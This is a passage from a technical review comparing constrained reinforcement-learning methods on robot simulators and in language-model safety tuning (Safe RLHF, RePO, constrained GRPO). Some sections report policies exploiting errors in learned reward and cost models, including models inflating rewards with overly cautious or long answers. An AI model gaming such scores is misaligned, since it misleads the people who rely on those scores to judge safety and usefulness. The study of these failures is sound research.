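On Point Circle, the fixed-weight method earned more reward than min-max PPO at less than half the safety cost. Its policy was well within the cost limit, so the best feasible policy would have earned at least as much. Min-max PPO evidently did not find that policy, regardless of any theoretical guarantee that it converges in the long run.

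CRPO did best on Point Circle and Reacher Reach and by far the worst on Walker Pathway. The Walker result is odd because unconstrained PPO earned 10,434 there at a cost of 21.8, so reward steps alone would have met the limit of 25. One possible cause is that the program divides the limit by the episode length and tests the cost per step. A robot that falls early incurs a large cost over few steps, so it could fail this test with a total cost far below 25. If so, the poor result comes from this version of the switching test and is weak evidence about alternating methods in general.

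P3O had the most wins in Tomilin and colleagues' comparison but met the limit on none of OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 50 times more steps than OmniSafe did, on different tasks and with different code, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the different results.

### How the cost limit changes the ranking

Spoor and colleagues examined fixed and learned multipliers more closely in a study from October 2025, revised in March 2026. For each of four navigation and four velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They used the resulting trade-off curve to estimate the best fixed multiplier, λ*, for a particular cost limit.

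They then compared three methods at two limits per task: PPO with λ* fixed, PPO with the ordinary gradient update of λ, and PPO with the PID update. They ran every setting ten times for 35 million steps per run, which brought the study to 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours. Each table cell gives the average reward, with the cost in brackets, and bold marks the highest reward within the limit.

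| Task | Limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10 | **43.4 (3.9)** | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Point Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | **46.1 (23.4)** |
| Point Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | **6.6 (9.1)** | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Point Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Point Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | **0.5 (7.8)** | 3.8 (15.6) |
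| Point Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | **5.4 (24.9)** |
| Point Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | **0.6 (8.9)** | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Point Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | **5.5 (20.4)** |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | **1,683 (24.5)** | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | **1,713 (347)** |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | **3,128 (22.6)** | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410) | **3,400 (382)** | 4,089 (418) |
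| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | **2,965 (16.8)** |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | **4,089 (284)** | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | **3,332 (18.6)** |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506) | **2,727 (323)** | 2,204 (377) |

The gradient update did best in seven settings, the PID update in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method met the limit of 25 on Point Goal. Changing only the limit often changed which method did best. On the navigation tasks, the gradient update did best in three of the four comparisons at a limit of 10 but in none at 25, where the PID update did best in three. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that researchers should test each method at several limits.

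They attribute the changes to the shape of the trade-off curve. On Point Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat, so a limit of 10 gives up much more reward than a limit of 25. On Point Button, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. An exact trade-off curve can't become steeper as the cost rises, so the second steep section on Hopper appears either because the network can't represent every policy or because training was imperfect.

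Other results also point to imperfect training. A looser limit can only increase the best attainable reward, yet the gradient update earned 1,683 on Hopper at both limits, and raising the limit from 25 to 400 on Ant reduced the reward for both learned multipliers. Many of the differences are within the noise. The fixed multiplier's reward was 4,089 on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 1,972, and −2,602 on Ant, with a standard deviation of 6,697.

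The PID update may have been at a disadvantage. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, with no derivative term and an integral gain of 0.0001. With that setting, a policy that exceeds the cost limit by 10 adds only 0.001 to the multiplier λ at each update, or 1.75 over the whole run if λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps. On Point Goal with a limit of 10, training started at λ = 1 and the estimated λ* was 4.67, so the multiplier may still have been rising when training ended, which would explain the final cost of 27.5.

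The fixed-multiplier runs also differ from a true weighted sum. At every update, Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, as Stooke and colleagues had done, so a fixed λ sets the ratio between the two lengths, and the actual weight on cost changes during training. With exact gradients, every small step would lower the cost if λ were above 1, because the cost part would be longer than the reward part, and would raise the reward if λ were below 1. The trade-offs between these extremes must therefore come partly from noise, smoothing and the length of training. Rescaling did not make a usable multiplier easier to find, as the estimates of λ* ranged from 0.07 on Hopper to 7.95 on Point Button.

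### Correcting actions with a filter

All three families train one policy on both objectives. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates the objectives between two networks. A task policy proposes an action, a safety filter changes it if necessary, and the robot carries out the filtered action. PPO trains the task policy on reward alone, using the results of the filtered actions.

The filter relies on a safety critic, Q_h(s, a). It estimates the worst harm that will ever occur if the robot takes action a in state s and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A value of zero or less means that the robot can stay safe. In a deterministic system, the exact critic satisfies

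Q_h(s, a) = max( h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) )

where h(s) is positive in unsafe states and s′ is the next state. A separate backup policy learns to supply the safest next action a′. The filter then learns to choose an action a that minimises

‖a − a_task‖² + λ max(0, Q_h(s, a) + δ)

where a_task is the proposed action and δ is a safety margin. Training raises λ gradually to a large maximum. If no action is safe, the second term still favours the least harmful one, so the robot doesn't need a separate emergency controller.

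Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a fixed penalty, a min-max method with a multiplier for each state, and their adaptation of CRPO. The first test was a double integrator, an object on a line whose acceleration the agent controls. The object must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. Each method had three training runs and 4,096 test episodes. In 350 of the episodes, the object started too fast and too near the edge for braking to keep it inside.

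From the other starting states, FAITH stayed safe every time and earned the most reward of the methods that did so. Its average was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the theoretically best controller. The min-max method's results varied widely between runs, and the CRPO version crossed the boundary. The penalty method gave up more reward or more safety, depending on its weight. From the 350 hopeless starts, however, a penalty weight of 100 limited the harm as well as FAITH did.

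On a Safety Gym task in which a car circles inside a boundary, FAITH was safe in all test episodes and earned a reward of 19.2. Every other method had safety violations.

The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of a protected area. Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty, min-max and CRPO methods because they performed poorly on a humanoid, so the table has no direct evidence about the three families. It compares FAITH with an unfiltered policy and with a barrier-function filter that treats the robot as a single moving point. A higher α lets the robot approach the protected area faster.

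| Method | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: reward | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier filter, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier filter, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Barrier filter, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
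| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In walking, FAITH had about 2 unsafe episodes in 4,096, against about 12 for the barrier filter that earned the same reward. When something pushed the robot, FAITH was less than one percentage point safer than the most cautious barrier filter, which could be chance, and earned 31% less reward. It had learned to fall away from the protected area when it couldn't stay upright.

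### Where the competition goes

FAITH removes gradient conflict from the task policy, whose updates contain no safety term. But part of the conflict moves to the filter, whose loss is a weighted sum that balances safety against staying close to the proposed action.

This version of the problem is easier. Suppose the task policy proposes an acceleration of 1, and Q_h + δ equals a − 0.5, so that accelerations up to 0.5 are safe. The filter minimises

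(a − 1)² + λ max(0, a − 0.5)

At λ = 0.5 the answer is 0.75, which is unsafe. At any λ of 1 or more it is exactly 0.5. The filter has an exact penalty, so any large enough weight works, but how large depends on the units. If the predicted harm rose only a tenth as fast with acceleration, λ would have to be at least 10.

In experiments on the double integrator, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter reduced the safety rate from 100% to 0.01%, while doubling the maximum kept the rate at 100% and barely reduced reward. The circling car was less sensitive, and the same cut left its safety rate at 95%.

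The task policy also has to learn what the filter will do. When Zhang and colleagues trained it without the filter and added the filter afterwards, the car's reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0. Training through the filter also creates a moving target, because every change to the filter changes the reward for a proposed action. This seems to have done little harm here, because a task policy trained from scratch with a finished, frozen filter received a reward of 18.5.

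With a perfect filter, the best task policy solves the original constrained problem, but a learned filter depends on the accuracy of its safety critic. On the double integrator, leaving the backup policy's experience out of the training data reduced the average safety rate to 84%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic then had to evaluate actions unlike any in its training data. Errors in value estimates therefore still affect the method, though now through the filter.

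### Why the comparisons are hard to trust

Researchers who introduce a method usually run the competing methods themselves, as in the papers on CRPO and MICE, and they have more reason to tune their own. *SteinGate* (2026), which introduces a new method, reports that min-max PPO and TRPO stayed above the cost limit. In the CRAX results, min-max PPO was the safest method. Both findings may be correct, since the tasks and settings differ, but they would lead an engineer to opposite conclusions about whether to use min-max PPO.

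Some papers take their baselines from a shared library. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adapts all its baselines from OmniSafe. This reduces differences in code, which can change results a lot. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on one button task and got 12%, 70% and 3% of the unconstrained reward. Two implementations of min-max PPO got 72% and 7% on a humanoid task.

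Even within one codebase, a setting unrelated to safety can reverse a ranking. Tomilin and colleagues set PPO's clipping limit for policy updates to 0.3 in their main experiments. Lowering it to 0.1 raised the rewards of min-max PPO, the PID method and P3O on Point Push from 25–34 to about 81, while costs stayed close to 25. FOCOPS, which has no such setting, earned about 50 in the same test. Three of FOCOPS's six wins in the main comparison were on Point Push.

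The reliability of these comparisons also depends on the number of training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three runs and 22% with five, and that more runs narrowed it only slowly. On two tasks, three runs gave similar results by chance, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. The Safety Gym and FAITH comparisons both used three runs.

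Most comparisons use one cost limit, usually 25. Tomilin and colleagues also tried 15 and 35, but only for min-max PPO. Lowering the limit to 15 reduced reward more than raising it to 35 increased it, as expected from the shape of an exact trade-off curve. These runs don't show whether CRPO or a fixed weight would have ranked differently at 15.

Final costs also leave out the harm done during training. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the average cost over the whole run, but many later tables give only the final policy's cost. On CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, min-max PPO, the PID method and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but finished within it. P3O, which had the most wins overall, exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 over the run, which is more than the limit itself. The PID method's violations were smaller than min-max PPO's wherever either method had any.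 The CRAX analysis didn't include CRPO or the fixed weight. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, counts violations during training for CRPO, P3O and min-max versions of SAC.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where the cost signal is exact and collisions cause no harm. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to complex real systems. Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a real humanoid robot, which regained its balance after a light push and, after a strong one, fell away from the boxes that stood in for a person. They present this as a demonstration, report no success rates, and didn't measure the effects of sensor noise or control delays.

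## How have these methods been used to train language models?

Developers who tune a language model with reinforcement learning face a similar conflict between helpfulness and safety. The most complete answer to a dangerous request is also the most harmful, but a model that avoids harm by refusing every request is useless. The usual approach is to learn one score for helpfulness and another for harm, then balance the two.

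### Prompts and responses as a CMDP

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which they prefer. A cost model can learn to score harm in the same way. Both score only the finished response. The CMDP is then

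maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is a prompt, y is a response, and R and C are their scores. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started as.

C is a prediction, unlike a count of collisions from a robot's sensors, so the policy may learn to exploit errors in C. However, a program can sample many responses to the same prompt, while a robot can rarely return to exactly the same state. Some methods use these repeated samples to avoid training a critic.

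### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied min-max training to this problem. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or harmful using 14 categories of harm. The cost model was trained on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so a positive score means harmful and a negative score means safe.

The annotators agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) later found that reward models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained on one, which also supports using separate models.

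Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The multiplier follows

λ ← λ · exp(αλ(C̄ − d))

where C̄ is a running average of the cost model's scores and α is a learning rate. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ rises by about 4% if it is 0.5 and 8% if it is 1. It never reaches zero. The method estimates separate advantages for reward and cost, and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did.

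Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, in three rounds. By human judgment, harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round used new preference data and the last two added prompts written to make the model misbehave.

To compare Safe RLHF directly with weighted sums, Dai and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

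In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should do as well here. Several policies can tie for best under a fixed weight, but the KL penalty leaves only one, and at the right weight that policy also solves the constrained problem. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from the coarse list of fixed weights it was compared with, or from how its own weight changed during training.

Like an entropy bonus, the KL penalty also dampens oscillation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) illustrates its min-max method with one prompt and two responses. The problem is the two-action example with a KL penalty of weight 0.05 towards a reference policy that already has p = 0.3. The policy's equation becomes

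dx/dt = 1 − λ − 0.05(x + 0.847)

With ordinary steps of 0.1, the swings near the solution would shrink by about 18% per loop instead of growing.

### Limits on the reward itself

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how training too hard against a reward model can make responses worse by the standard the model was meant to predict. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used min-max training to stop before responses get worse. Their constraints concern the range in which a score remains useful, rather than harm.

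One study trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human's, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As training raised either score, the average of six other text measures first improved and then declined. The study used the turning points as targets, which were about 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for purpose when the two scores were considered jointly. The trained model had to reach both targets while staying as close as possible to the original model.

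Moskovitz and colleagues trained a separate value function for each objective and combined the resulting advantages as

A = (N − Σσ(μ_i)) A₀ + Σσ(μ_i) A_i

Here A₀ is the advantage for staying close to the original model, A_i is the advantage for score i, N is the number of scores, and μ_i is a multiplier. The function σ keeps each weight between 0 and 1. In the version that had to hit the targets exactly, they replaced σ with a function that ranges from −1 to 1, so training could also push a score down. They noted that the combined value changes with the multipliers even if the policy stays the same, as it does for a combined critic.

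The value estimates were also inaccurate early in training and could move the multipliers in the wrong direction, so Moskovitz and colleagues updated them using the rewards actually received in the rest of each episode.

Two constrained versions did better than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced the final result. Finding the targets still requires some access to the true measure of quality, and the experiment used automatic text measures instead of human ratings.

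### Harmful answers behind a safe average

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, and costs can be negative, so a very safe response can offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, even though the second response is harmful.

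Their method, RePO, penalises max(0, C) for each response, so the safe response counts as 0 and the average becomes 2.5. The policy update uses only the reward for safe responses, and the reward minus λ times the cost for unsafe ones. The weight λ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls. RePO is closest to the min-max methods, but it also applies a switch like CRPO's to each response.

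A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so it can't meet this limit exactly if any response is harmful. With enough sampling, λ will eventually reach the cap that Peng and colleagues set, and RePO will then use a fixed penalty.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs for one objective and then the other. The table gives the change in the reward model's average score, the average cost, and the share of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 judged safe.

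| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
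| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had an average cost well below zero, yet the cost model classified almost a quarter of its responses as unsafe. RePO did better by both measures, but GPT-4 still classified more than a quarter of its responses as unsafe. The cost model and GPT-4 evaluated responses to mostly different prompts, so the difference between their results doesn't directly measure the cost model's error. RePO was also trained against the cost model that evaluated it.

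A signed cost can cause problems even when every response complies, because it keeps rewarding the model for reducing the cost further. *LACONIC* (2026), a min-max method that limits response length, tested a cost that becomes negative below the limit. On a small mathematics model, average response length fell below 10 tokens and accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%, although performance later recovered. A signed harm cost could similarly reward a model for making safe answers more evasive.

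Other methods aim for a stronger guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. Its method still limits the average cost, but offers a guarantee that holds with high probability. This guards against an unlucky sample of test prompts but not against safety compensation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of just the average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

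### Switching and projecting gradients

Alternating updates have been used less often to limit harm. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead uses them to shorten a model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy close to a reference model's.

Projection is more common when a developer fine-tunes an already safe model on a new task, which can weaken its safety training. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) checks whether the task and safety gradients conflict. If they do, it projects the task gradient, as some alternating methods do, then adds a fixed multiple of the safety gradient. Unlike those methods, it uses supervised training and sets no cost limit.

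*NeuronGuard* (2026) found conflicts between the safety and task gradients in a large share of fine-tuning steps. It projects only one of them, chosen at random, so that it doesn't always favor the same objective. When it projects the safety gradient, the combined step can still make the model less safe, as with KFCPO.

### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This avoids a critic's lag and bias, but dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the multiplier.

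Suppose two responses have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the base reward is 1 minus the harm score. With a penalty of λ times the harm score, the total is 1 − (1 + λ) × harm. At λ = 0, the totals are 0.8 and 0.4, and the advantages are +1 and −1. At λ = 4, the totals are 0 and −2, but the advantages are still +1 and −1, so raising the multiplier λ by any amount does not change the update.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case with several scores. If a program combines the scores before normalising them, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the others. The paper's min-max method normalises the reward and each cost separately, then applies the multipliers.

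They tested it on school mathematics problems, where the aim was to shorten the answers and the constraints required them to be correct and in the right format. The table gives the share of correct answers for three model sizes.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max PPO, with critics | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| Min-max GRPO, combine first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
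| Min-max GRPO, normalise first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

In a driving test, the policy that normalised first stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of ordinary scenes, compared with 88.7% for the one that combined first. Both missed the 99% target. On harder synthetic scenes, min-max PPO had the highest overall score of the trained policies, at 0.536, while the new method scored 0.516, so removing the critic didn't always help.

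*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) avoids a critic in a different way, by combining min-max training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs instead of having it explore. It also replaces a limit on every response with a limit on the average across responses.

### When the harm score is wrong

Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful in the first round, but only 85.9% in the third. A policy can also learn to exploit such errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples in which models raised a learned reward by giving overly cautious or overly long answers.

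Even a score that ranks responses well can push the multiplier λ to the wrong value. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) analyses a min-max method that limits the rate of harmful answers to ε. As with a biased cost critic, if the scorer's average is too high by b, the true rate settles at ε − b, unless λ ends at zero or at its cap.

Han trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. The scorer put the refusal rate at 18% when it was actually 2%. With that 16-point error, the measured rate could meet the limit only if the true rate were −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the harm limit.

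Han used responses labelled by another language model to correct the scores used for the penalty and the multiplier. The base reward kept the original scores, which still ranked the responses well. The table gives averages over three training runs, with harm measured on about 1,025 adversarial prompts and refusals on 100 harmless ones.

| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
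|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Min-max GRPO, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Min-max GRPO, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Both min-max versions normalised the scores separately, as Girgis and colleagues recommend. With ordinary GRPO normalisation, adding the limits left harm at 10.2%, even though the harm multiplier rose above 3.

Correcting the scores doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within the limit on new prompts. In another set of runs, Han tightened the harm limit from 20% to 10% and then 5%, and harm on the test prompts fell from 12.0% to 7.6% and then 6.5%. The final 6.5% exceeds the 5% limit because the multiplier is adjusted using only the training prompts.
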